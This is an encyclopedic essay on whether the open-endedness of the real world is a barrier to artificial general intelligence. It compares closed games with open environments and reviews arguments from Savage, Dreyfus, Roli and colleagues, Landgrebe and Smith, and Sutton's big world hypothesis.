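# Open-ended real-world complexity as a barrier to artificial general intelligence

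## How a closed game differs from the open world

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call an environment closed when its possible situations, moves, rules and goals are fixed in advance. Chess is the standard example. In an open world, such as a street, kitchen or office, new kinds of objects, events, rules or goals can appear that nobody listed beforehand. A chess program beat the world champion in 1997, but a quarter of a century later, driverless cars were only starting to carry passengers in a handful of cities. Researchers disagree about why progress in the open world took so much longer, and about whether its open-endedness is still a barrier to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do or learn the range of things people can.

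AI researchers studied games first partly because games are limited. A game's rules narrow its scope, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), and that makes a game a better first thing to study than the whole real world.

### Agents, environments and policies

The terms in this section come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions affect and its observations come from. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto assign whatever the agent cannot change at will to the environment, so the environment usually includes a robot's own motors. A policy is the rule the agent uses to turn observations into actions. For chess, the natural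 reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

Most real agents cannot observe everything that matters, and researchers usually model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future.) *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. The modeller lists every state the building and robot can be in, every action, the probability of each next state, the reward for each step, and the probability of each observation. The robot never observes the state directly, so it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every state the modeller listed, and updates it after each action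 and observation.

Their smallest example has four squares in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot starts with equal belief in each of the three ordinary squares and tries to move east. The move works 90% of the time and otherwise sends the robot west, though it stays in place if it hits a wall. If it does not see the goal, its belief becomes 10% for the first square, 45% for the second and 45% for the last. After another move east and still no goal, its belief in the last square rises to 74%, so it has a good idea of where it is without having seen a landmark.

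Planning with belief states depends on a complete list of possible states. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and they count the need to list every state individually as a weakness of their methods. A belief state represents uncertainty about which listed state is the true one, but not about whether the list is complete. A situation missing from the list gets no probability, however strong the evidence for it. An engineer can add an entry called "something else", but then has to supply its probabilities and rewards, which nobody knows.

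### Chess and the road closure

A self-driving car can come upon a road closure that is missing from its map. On November 5, 2026, for example, three driverless Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, according to the Associated Press report *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that its recent encounters with construction zones on that freeway involved no collisions or injuries.

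Chess has the same six kinds of piece and the same rules throughout a game. For a self-driving car at a lane closure, both the objects and the rules can change. The closure may consist of cones, a parked truck, a strip of tape or a worker with a sign, and the worker's hand signal can override the painted lines. Both chess players can also see the whole board, while the car's cameras cannot see past the truck to where the lane reopens.

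A chess program also has a perfect simulator. It can compute exactly which position follows from any move, so it can examine millions of possible futures before it moves. No engineer has such a simulator for a road crew. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of work by the game researcher Julian Togelius and colleagues, identifies this as the main limit on planning programs, because they need fast, accurate simulation, which is not available at scale for the real world or for most modern video games.

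In chess, checkmate determines the winner. A self-driving car at a road-work closure has to weigh safety, traffic law, delay and the crew's convenience, and these conflict. If it stops suddenly in a live lane, it protects the crew but endangers the driver behind. A game can also be replayed. Sutton and Barto describe a game as an episode, after which everything resets and the next one begins independently of how the last one ended. A chess program can lose a million games and use only electricity, but a car cannot drive into a work zone a million times to find out what happens, and the next day's crew will set out its cones differently.

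Textbooks sort environments along several standard dimensions. Four of them matter here, and poker makes a useful third case.

| | Chess | Poker | Car at the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent observe everything relevant? | Yes | No, opponents hide their cards | No |
| Does an action have one certain result? | Yes | No, the deal is random | No |
| Does the agent know the rules? | Yes | Yes | Traffic law mostly, this site's arrangements no |
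| How many agents? | Two, opposed | Several, opposed | Many, mostly cooperating |

Poker involves hidden information and chance, but it is still closed because every card that can appear is one of fifty-two. Openness is therefore distinct from the difficulty that hidden information and chance add. It also does not depend on whether a task is physical. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt handles real objects, but the lighting is constant, the parts are known, and only two actions are possible. A program that gathers news on the internet has no body, yet it encounters things its designers never listed.

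Xu and Ren (2022), in *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI*, separate openness from complexity. They class the environment of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as artificial, simple and closed. They class ImageNet, a large collection of photographs for testing image recognition, as real and complex but closed, and only the human environment as real, complex and open. They call an environment open if its causes and effects change over time to some extent. This definition is narrower than one based on the appearance of things not listed in advance, since a street whose physics never changes can still contain an object no one has seen before.

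### Small worlds and large ones

Decision theorists faced the problem of an incomplete list of possibilities long before roboticists did. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, gives the example of a cook making an omelette. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. With three actions and two possible states of the egg, a table of six consequences covers the whole decision. If the cook is also unsure whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, Savage doubles the number of states to four and analyzes the decision the same way.

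With enough additions of this kind, a person could in principle settle on one plan for the rest of life. Savage links this ideal to the proverb "Look before you leap" and calls it "utterly ridiculous" when carried to its extreme, because no one could come close to doing it. The opposing proverb tells people to cross a bridge when they come to it. He argues that, in practice, people confine their attention to a world small enough for them to look before they leap.

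A small world in Savage's sense is a coarse description of what he calls the grand world. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, have 4,096 possible states, and "the brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 of them. A small world also groups consequences together. A man choosing between a sedan and a convertible treats "owning the convertible" as a certain result, though its value to him depends on whether he gets his holiday in the sun and whether anyone in the family falls ill.

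Lumping states together can go wrong without any visible sign. Savage shows that a small world can satisfy all his axioms of rational choice and still yield probabilities that disagree with those of the grand world. He derives the condition under which they agree, then concedes that it "seems incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". He has no general rule for choosing a small world and leaves the choice to judgment and experience. Engineers who give a car the states "lane open" and "lane closed" have made such a choice, and nothing in their model would reveal that it leaves out the worker holding the sign.

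The term "large world" came after Savage. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore uses the proverbs to define a world as small if it is always feasible to look before you leap, and large if you must sometimes wait to cross a bridge until you come to it. Savage thought looking before leaping was infeasible even in chess or planning a picnic, so chess is large by this definition. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) instead calls a world small if the learner fully knows its structure and large if the learner fails to anticipate something relevant, which makes chess small. The definitions differ on whether a large world has too many possibilities to work through or has possibilities that nobody can write down at all. Much of the later argument about AI depends on the same ambiguity.

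### Description length

Another measure of an environment is its description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The instruction "print 01 ten times" produces the string 01010101010101010101. The string 01101000111010110010, which looks like a record of twenty coin flips, has no obvious instruction shorter than itself. The difference hardly matters at twenty characters, but at a million, the instruction for the repeating string is only a few digits longer, while the coin flips almost certainly need a program about as long as the record. Most strings are like the coin flips. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten binary digits, because there are too few short programs to produce more of them.

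Something that looks complicated can have a short description. The digits of pi look patternless, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants, and Savage used pi as an example of something a person may not know but could work out by logic alone. Chess is similar, because its rules fit on a few pages and a short program can generate every legal position, although there are far more positions than any computer could store. Nobody has a comparably short program for generating everything that can happen at a roadworks. Short physical laws may underlie all of it, but describing a particular street on a particular night also takes a very large amount of information that the laws do not contain.

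### What the game-playing programs achieved

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions. Go has too many possible moves per turn for that method, so AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained to identify promising moves and positions. It beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

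StarCraft II and Dota 2 are video games in which players act in real time and see only part of the map, whereas chess players take turns and see the whole board. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in a version of the game restricted to a small selection of its characters. By October of that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of StarCraft II players on the game's official ladder. Both games were still closed, because their designers had fixed the characters and units, the software determined the winner, and the programs could practise on copies of the game for as long as their developers paid for the computing. By OpenAI's count, its program played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota 2.

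Skill learned in a closed game can fail to transfer when the game changes slightly, even in a game much simpler than those above. In the Atari game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, built variations that shift the paddle, add a wall in the middle or put several balls in play. They note that people adapt to such versions easily, while neural networks trained on the original do not. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) reports that a network trained on standard Breakout scored at most 3 points on altered versions with the same dynamics, so it had largely learned what the screen looked like. Further training did not reliably help. With a simple rectangle added to the game, networks already trained on the original struggled to pass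 200 points in the time that networks trained from scratch took to pass 300.

It is less clear how far this generalises. The networks were small, and each was trained on one game. Kansky and colleagues report that their own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects, handled the variations without further training. That suggests the brittleness came from the learning method rather than from Breakout itself. But their system relied on separate vision software to divide the screen into objects, and on a real street, picking out the objects is a good part of the problem. The abstract of *Endless Frontiers?*, a talk at a workshop on artificial open worlds, instead attributes the brittleness to the games, whose tightly defined tasks, fixed point of view and mostly static worlds encourage policies that fit only those games.

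### Which general intelligence?

Whether any of this is a barrier to AGI depends on what the term means, and people don't agree on that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes AGI as a contested concept and says the same system can qualify under one definition but not another. Its example is the 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of general intelligence, in which people largely agreed on what the model had done but not on whether it counted.

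In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten areas and deliberately leave out motor skills and touch. Morris and colleagues, whose earlier scheme is widely used, also treated physical abilities as adding to a system's generality but not required for it, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Under definitions like these, an AI could reach AGI and still be unable to clear a kitchen table. Hendrycks and colleagues do include some abilities that the open world demands, such as solving novel problems on the spot and storing new long-term memories. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 57% overall on their scale and zero on long-term memory storage.

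Definitions of artificial general intelligence based on occupations cover much more of the open world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a common definition in expert surveys requires systems to match or beat an ordinary person in most professions. These professions include nursing, electrical work and road maintenance, so a system must handle events such as an unplanned closure to meet the definition. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes testing adaptation itself by giving a machine the same practice time as a typical human on a sample of all the games people have designed or might design for one another, then comparing the results.

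### Four explanations of the gap

Explanations of why AI mastered closed games so much sooner differ on whether the gap between those games and the open world is one of kind or of size, and on whether it can be measured. Some argue that no algorithm can capture the open world, because the possible uses of things cannot be put in a list for an algorithm to search. On this view the gap is one of kind, and counting states cannot measure it. Others argue that the world is always bigger than the agent. Any agent can store only a fraction of what its surroundings contain, so it must keep learning and discarding information for as long as it operates. On this second view the gap is one of size and should be measured against the agent's own capacity, but a larger agent does not close it.

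A third group focuses on how fast a system learns. According to NYU's summary, Togelius and colleagues would expect a truly general player to learn a new game in about the time a skilled human needs, perhaps tens of hours. The puzzle-game test ARC-AGI-3 measures learning speed by giving people and machines the same unfamiliar tasks. The remaining explanation is that training has been too uniform. If so, the gap is again a matter of degree and shrinks as training environments become more varied, and tests in environments held back from training can measure what remains of it.

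The last two camps interpret the altered Breakout screens differently. Those who emphasize variety note that the network had trained on only one version of Breakout, and they would train the next one on thousands. Those who emphasize speed of learning point out that a person doesn't need thousands of versions, and they ask how long the network takes to recover once the rectangle appears.

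## The view that no algorithm can capture the open world

Some philosophers and biologists argue that the open world differs in kind from a closed game, so no amount of computing power or training data will let a program cope with it as people and animals do. The argument goes back to early attempts to express everyday knowledge in logic. Its best-known recent version concerns the uses of ordinary objects.

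### The frame problem

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in formal logic that someone who looks up a friend's number and dials it will end up talking to the friend. Their premises were that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, the book lists the friend, and the friend is at home. The proof failed because the premises did not imply that the caller would still have the telephone after opening the book, or that the friend would still be at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add this as an assumption.

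The frame problem is that a logical description has to state what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts that can vary, that could take 100,000 statements. McCarthy and Hayes suggested assuming by default that anything not mentioned in an action's description stays the same.

McCarthy and Hayes had more trouble with exceptions. A call to a friend will fail if someone has torn out the phone book page, if the phone company printed the wrong number, or if the friend has fallen ill. The list of exceptions is endless, so an engineer cannot rule out each one separately. McCarthy and Hayes tentatively proposed that a program should conclude that a call normally succeeds unless it has information to the contrary. Such a program still has to work out which information bears on the call. Philosophers now often use "frame problem" for this wider question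 of how an agent can tell what is relevant.

The 100,000 statements are a problem even in a closed environment, where someone has listed every action and fact. The exceptions connect the frame problem to the open world.

### Microworlds

Around 1970, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to avoid these difficulties by starting small. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU obeyed English commands about simulated blocks, such as one to pick up a big red block. The researchers called such a domain a microworld and hoped to enlarge and combine microworlds until they covered everyday life.

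Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert listed what a program would need to know to understand a child called Janet, who offers her lollipop in exchange for another child's ball. The list included time, ownership, bargaining, anger and the value of food compared with toys. They wrote that it seemed endless at first but was "only large."

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought they had no grounds for that belief. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1992), an updated edition of a 1972 book, uses ownership as an example. SHRDLU determined whether it owned a block by checking for the tag "owned". A program that understood owning would have to connect it with gifts, purchases and receipts, and through them with law and custom. Dreyfus concluded that "there is no such thing as a blocks world". The theatre and the business world are worlds in his sense, but each is a local version of an everyday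 world that the people in it already share. On this view, nobody can build the everyday world by joining microworlds, because each real part of it presupposes the whole.

Results at the time supported him. Minsky and Papert admitted in 1973 that attempts to extend SHRDLU had not gone very far. Another MIT program, by David Waltz, could interpret drawings of straight-edged solids, including shadows and cracks, but it relied on the ways straight lines can meet, so it did not work on curved objects.

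These failures show that particular methods did not extend, which is weaker than showing that no method could. Papert made this complaint in 1968 in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, where he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, wrote that slow progress did not surprise him because he had always thought AI would probably be a difficult scientific problem. Dreyfus himself wrote in 1992 that nobody had proved this sort of AI impossible.

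Dreyfus mainly criticized AI built from facts and rules. He believed that common sense consists largely of skills, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. He and his brother Stuart, an engineer, were therefore more hopeful about neural networks. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* argues that a network can learn to respond to situations without anyone having a theory of them. But the brothers worried about how a network would generalize, because any set of examples fits several different rules for what comes next. A network might require human needs, emotions and a humanlike body to generalize as people do.

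Language models support the first of these points but are evidence against the second. They can answer questions about stories like Janet's even though nobody wrote a theory of bargaining for them. They have no body and no desire for lollipops, so generalizing sensibly about such stories does not seem to require either.

### The uses of a screwdriver

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, make a stronger claim than Dreyfus did. They argue that AGI is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. That includes today's AI programs and the robots they control. The argument is about affordances, the possibilities for action that an object or situation offers a particular agent. It has four premises and a conclusion:

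1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
2. An algorithm can work only with possibilities that were defined in advance, explicitly or implicitly, and with what follows logically from them.
3. Organisms find and exploit uses that were on no list.
4. General intelligence requires this ability.
5. Therefore no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues give the example of a screwdriver, which people use to turn screws, open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. They call the number of uses indefinite, which they distinguish from infinite, because the uses depend on what agents want and can do, and both keep changing. They add that one use cannot be deduced from another. Someone may know that a screwdriver opens paint cans without knowing that it can wedge a door.

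Suppose a household robot has to stop a door from slamming, and a screwdriver is the only loose object within reach. A traditional planning program searches for a sequence of actions using the properties and rules its engineers gave it. If they recorded only that a screwdriver turns screws, the program can't deduce that it could also hold the door. If they also recorded that a screwdriver is thin, rigid and tapered, and that objects like that can jam a door, the program finds the solution. Roli and colleagues accept this but say the program has discovered nothing, because the solution was already implicit in its premises.

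They think probabilities do not help either. A robot could keep improving its estimates of how well the screwdriver turns different screws without ever considering the door. The belief states described in the previous section have the same limitation.

The robot could also experiment. Roli and colleagues imagine one that has to open a coconut with only an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. By moving about at random, it might discover that the block is hard and has sharp corners. But it would not know that these properties matter for opening the coconut, or that being able to push the block to the left does not. They argue that when a solution takes several such steps and none of them brings visible progress, the robot can reach it only by luck.

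Roli and colleagues draw their main empirical support from artificial life, a field that tries to evolve digital organisms in computer simulations. In one simulation, Avida, some organisms evolved into parasites that fed on others. But they could eat only what the programmers had defined as potential food, and Roli and colleagues report that all such simulations eventually stop producing anything more complex. Their theory predicts this result, but it would also be expected if the simulated worlds simply contained too little to discover. A real screwdriver has a weight, a stiffness and a melting point whether or not an engineer has recorded them, so a robot in a real kitchen has more to discover than an organism in Avida.

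### Does a program need the list?

People cannot list all the uses of a screwdriver either. Someone who jams a screwdriver under a door does so without consulting such a list, so the lack of a list cannot be what separates people from programs.

A program also doesn't need a list of cases to handle each case as it comes. A calculator can add any two numbers that fit on its screen without storing a table of sums. Roli and colleagues could reply that sums form a well-defined set, while the possible uses of an object do not. This difference is real, and it means nobody can guarantee in advance that a program will recognize every use. But people can't guarantee this either, and they miss many uses. A program with general intelligence would need to recognize about as many as people do.

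The second premise relies on a broad sense of "defined in advance". The phrase could mean that engineers listed the uses, or only that they supplied general knowledge from which uses follow. A robot that can measure the gap under a door and predict how rigid objects behave when pushed into it doesn't need to be told which objects can serve as door wedges. Roli and colleagues would call its solution implicit in its programming, but a starting point that is fixed only in that sense may not limit the robot much. The English alphabet has had the same 26 letters for centuries, and writers can still use it to describe tools that nobody has invented yet.

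The coconut example shows that blind search can be slow. Roli and colleagues ask how long a single step would take the robot, not whether the robot could take it. A robot that had already broken other things against hard corners would not have to start at random.

They also consider whether deep learning is an exception to the argument, since a neural network forms its own categories from data. They conclude that its possibilities are still fixed in advance, because people choose the data, the variables and the score that training improves. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, applies this to language models. He writes that any pattern a model finds, however subtle, was already in its data, even if no human could have seen it.

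People choose the score, but that choice doesn't determine what a network has to represent to do well. A language model trained to predict the next word in texts about carpentry, cooking and car repair will do better if it represents what tools can do, though its designers may never have thought about door wedges.

The same standard would disqualify animals. Roli and colleagues mention New Caledonian crows, which solve complex problems by improvising with objects. If a program's solution does not count as new because it was implicit in the program's design and data, then a crow's does not either, because it was implicit in the crow's inherited brain and experience in much the same way. Roli and colleagues need something other than the list to justify treating the two differently. Their candidate is that the crow wants the food, whereas in their view a program cannot want anything.

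### Relevance and goals

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that before an organism can reason about a problem, it has to pick out what matters from a mass of vague and incomplete cues. They call this relevance realization. In Savage's terms, it turns a large world into a small one. If a door starts banging while a baby is asleep, the parent will notice the draught, the gap under the door and the screwdriver on the shelf, and ignore the colour of the carpet. With a traditional program, the engineers do this work in advance when they decide what to represent.

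Jaeger and colleagues argue that algorithms "never even encounter" the problem of working out what is relevant, because nothing is good or bad for them. An organism must constantly rebuild itself or die, so food and poison matter to it without anyone having decided that they should. Even a bacterium swims towards nutrients. A program's goals, by contrast, come from the people who build or use it. Jaeger and colleagues add that an organism's goals, actions and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) continually shape one another, and they conclude that no algorithm can completely capture this process.

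Mutual dependence alone does not prevent computation. Ecologists routinely simulate predator and prey populations, which depend on each other, by updating both step by step. Roli and colleagues also report that researchers have programmed a model of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's abstract diagram of how an organism produces itself. But they argue that any such model will miss some of what organisms do, and that extending it to cover the missing behaviour will always leave something else out.

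They compare this with Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and note that mathematicians very rarely run into such statements. The comparison weakens their case for a practical barrier, because if the behaviours a program cannot capture are equally rare, the program could still do nearly everything that people do.

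It is also unclear why an agent needs a goal of its own before anything can be relevant to it. A babysitter told to keep the door quiet has the same reason to notice the screwdriver as the parent does. Whatever the source of the goal, some features of the room help the agent achieve it and others do not. A goal supplied by someone else doesn't determine what the agent would pursue without instructions, and the contrast between organisms and programs is more convincing on that point.

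That contrast matters to the conclusion about AGI mainly because Roli and colleagues, and later Jaeger, adopt a definition that lists setting and adjusting one's own goals among the features of general intelligence. A machine that could do any job on request but never chose one for itself would not be an AGI by that definition, though it would be by the job-based definitions in the previous section.

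### Can anyone model a complex system well enough?

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith use mathematics and physics to reach a similar conclusion in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. As Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems well enough. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible and compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

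They use "complex system" to mean a system whose behaviour depends on its context and history, so that averages taken over time or space lose essential information. Turbulent water is one of their simplest examples. The surroundings an AI would have to act in are full of such systems.

Rapaport, a computer scientist, objects that "nobody can" may mean either that no known mathematics is adequate or that no possible mathematics could be. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but in his view their evidence supports only the first. He contrasts their case with the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They support their claim that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come by citing the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

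Rapaport also questions whether AGI needs such an accurate model. Human drivers make mistakes in a complex world, and a self-driving car would be worth having if it caused fewer serious accidents than they do. Any model leaves things out, and an agent that tried to take everything into account would be unable to act. He also thinks AGI requires reproducing only what the brain does, not how it does it.

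Landgrebe and Smith replied that their argument never depended on perfect emulation. They say that science cannot model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation on its first attempt, and that nobody knows how to emulate such an animal at any level of accuracy. They argue that mathematics describes regularities and that this kind of behaviour is irregular.

This reply answers the charge of perfectionism but still assumes that engineers must model a behaviour before they can build something that produces it. But engineers have trained neural networks that converse, although nobody has a mathematical theory of conversation. Landgrebe and Smith deny that these are real conversations. They point out that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe, so no training data could cover them all. However, no training data could cover every chess position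 either, and chess programs play well in positions they have never encountered.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon asks whether the difficulty of modelling the world shows that human intelligence is not computational. People face the same unpredictable world as machines and have no accurate model of it either, so if people can cope, a computer might too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed that the argument Simon criticized was flawed but denied having made it. His point still applies to any argument that the world's unpredictability limits only machines.

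### Behaviour or agency

These arguments can be read as predictions about what machines will do or as descriptions of what machines are, and Roli and colleagues make both kinds of claim. "Algorithms cannot jury-rig" is a prediction about behaviour. They also discuss the objection that no experiment may be able to distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from real agency, and they grant that their argument might then have no practical importance. They reply that their account of organisms explains more than rival accounts do, including how living things maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason to accept the account as biology, but it does not provide a test for machines.

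Jaeger leans towards the second reading. He proposes replacing "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry", though he accepts that programs may outperform people at specific cognitive tasks. He says a language model will never set its own goals, because whatever autonomy it has serves someone else's purposes. He calls true AGI "extremely unlikely" within current methods, whereas the 2022 paper he co-wrote called it impossible. If anyone does create it, he expects that to happen in a biological laboratory.

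The same disagreement arises over the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that some people think language models have passed the test and therefore show signs of intelligence, while others think they have passed it but are still not intelligent.

If the claim is only about agency, no performance could count against it. A robot could run a household for ten years, improvising whenever something broke, and Jaeger could still call it mimicry. He might be right, but then the robot's lack of agency would not have stopped it from coping with the open world.

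If the claim is about behaviour, people can test it, but asking a language model for unusual uses of familiar objects is too easy. If it suggests wedging a door with a screwdriver, that use may have been in its training data, and the engine block and coconut example has been in print since 2022. A better test would use objects and problems designed after the model's training ended, with no published solutions. The machine's idea would have to work in practice, and people would attempt the same problems for comparison. Roli and colleagues would also need to say beforehand what would count as a new use. Otherwise they could explain away any success as implicit in the training data.

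Landgrebe and Smith predict more specifically that no one can engineer a machine that looks after young children in a playground or silences a heckler with a witty reply. Their definition of AGI also includes any machine that copes with the problems in people's surroundings about as well as people do. A machine that performed well enough across such tasks would therefore prove them wrong, whether or not it had goals of its own.

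## The view that the world is always bigger than the agent

Richard Sutton, who wrote a textbook with Andrew Barto that a generation of AI researchers learned from, does not object to algorithms but thinks the open world is hard because it is too large for any agent, living or artificial, to learn in advance. In his view, an agent therefore has to keep learning for as long as it operates. He and his former student Khurram Javed call this the big world hypothesis and published a short paper on it in 2024.

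Javed had given a more exact version in a March 2023 talk. According to Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, he argued that for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy even with unlimited data. Such an agent has no room to store the right response to every situation, so any policy it learns is an approximation.

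A network with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up two terabytes if each parameter needs two bytes. One video stream of 5 million bits per second would fill that space in 37 days. An agent therefore has to select what it keeps, but this need not make it perform badly, since most of the footage would be worthless.

Go also has too many positions to store, but AlphaGo won anyway because a good approximation was enough. The hypothesis can explain the gap in AI performance between games and streets only if approximations of a street are much worse. Sutton believes they are, and said in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, that "those approximations will be severe". One reason to agree with him is that describing the contents of a street takes much more information than describing the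 rules of Go.

### Why a bigger computer may not help

Sutton argues that the world will always be far more complex than any agent, however big, because it contains many other agents. Suppose that a company moves its program for predicting electricity prices to a computer ten times as powerful. If its competitors do the same, prices will depend partly on their more elaborate forecasts, so the company's program will have more to predict than before. More computing power also lets an agent take in data from more and sharper sensors, which gives it more to learn about.

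This argument is strongest where agents compete or have to anticipate one another, as in markets and traffic. It is weaker for a dishwashing robot, because giving the robot a faster chip doesn't make the dishes more complicated.

### Tracking and converging

A learning agent converges if it settles on one fixed answer, and it tracks if it keeps adjusting its answer to recent experience. An agent with too little memory can do better by tracking even in an environment that never changes, although engineers usually think of tracking as a method for changing environments.

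Imagine a robot that repeatedly travels round a loop of 20 floor tiles, ten white followed by ten black. Before each step, it has to predict the colour of the next tile. It cannot tell where it is, and it can store only one number. If it always predicts "white", it is right half the time, and no other fixed answer does better. If it stores the colour of the last tile and predicts that colour again, it is wrong only at the two borders between colours, so it is right 90% of the time. A robot with enough memory for the whole loop and its own position would be right every time and could stop learning after one lap.

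Tracking works here because neighbouring tiles are usually alike. If the tiles on a long floor were laid at random and 70% were white, a robot that always predicted white would be right 70% of the time, while one that copied the last tile would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Learning algorithms usually move a stored number only a fraction of the way towards each new observation, and this fraction is called the step size. Suppose white is 1, black is 0, and the robot predicts white whenever its number is above one half. With a step size of 1, it copies the last tile, so a single stained tile in the middle of a white stretch causes two errors, one at the stain and one at the tile after it. With a step size of 0.4, the stain lowers the robot's number from nearly 1 to about 0.6, so it keeps predicting white and makes only one error. However, it makes two errors at every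 real border instead of one. The best step size depends on how often the colour really changes and how often the robot sees a stain.

In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), Sutton, Koop and Silver described a similar black-and-white problem in which tracking beat any algorithm that converges. They found the same advantage in a program that learned to play Go. Go is a closed game with fixed rules, so openness did not cause the advantage. Even a closed game can be a big world if the agent is small enough. This sense of a big world is close to Binmore's sense of a large world and does not address possibilities that nobody can write down.

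*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) turns this idea into a goal for designers, that of maximizing average reward over an unlimited future with limited computing power. In ordinary machine learning, the gap in performance between an agent and a perfectly informed one shrinks towards zero, and then learning is finished, but with limited computing power the gap typically persists. Forgetting information that never becomes useful again does no harm under this goal.

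They also describe a common way to keep a price-forecasting program up to date. At the end of each month, engineers train a new network from scratch on the previous twelve months of data and discard the old one. This crude form of tracking wastes the computing that went into earlier networks, and the program can never learn a skill that requires more than a year of data.

### What a simulated big world would need

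Researchers studying such agents need an environment that is small enough for quick experiments but still too big for the agent. Vincent (2026) suggests letting the environment use more resources than the agent. The suggestion appears in *"RL in Big Worlds" Workshop @RLC2026*, a call for papers for a workshop that Sutton and Javed helped to organize.

Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, find existing tests unsuitable. In Permuted MNIST, for example, experimenters scramble the pixels of every image of a handwritten digit in the same way, train a network to recognize the digits, and occasionally switch to a new scrambling. Real environments rarely change so abruptly, and enlarging the network soon stops helping much. Kumar and colleagues propose two criteria for a better test.

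The first criterion Kumar and colleagues propose is that larger agents should always do substantially better. Let c be an agent's capacity, meaning how much information about its past it can carry forward, and let L(c) be the lowest average prediction error that any agent of that capacity can achieve. They call an environment k-complex if L(c) shrinks in proportion to 1/cᵏ. If k is 1, ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, however large the agent already is. If k is one half, the same cut takes a hundred times the capacity. In many classical problems the error instead falls exponentially, so it is soon almost zero and a larger agent has little left to gain. Kumar and colleagues took the idea from research on language models, whose error falls similarly as developers add computing power.

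This criterion gives some support to the idea of solving the problem with larger models. If k is 1, a hundred times the capacity reduces the error to a hundredth of its present level. The error never reaches zero, but a driverless car does not need it to. However, L(c) describes the best possible agent of each size, and by the second criterion that agent never stops learning.

The second criterion is that the best agent of any finite size should keep taking in new information forever, forgetting old information to make room. Kumar and colleagues want this to result from the agent's limits. An agent with unlimited memory could eventually have nothing more to learn, while a limited one would keep encountering useful information it had forgotten or never stored. They accept that limited memory alone does not guarantee this. If all past observations are equally useful for predicting the future,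 the agent gains nothing by replacing an old one with a new one and might as well stop learning. They say such environments do not reflect reality.

They also prove that an agent's prediction error is the sum of two parts, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting is the loss of useful information the agent once had, and implasticity is the failure to take in useful information from the latest observation. If a price forecaster discards everything it knew about winter demand, forgetting will add to its error the next December. If it ignores the opening of a large power station, implasticity will add to its error immediately.

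### An agent inside its world

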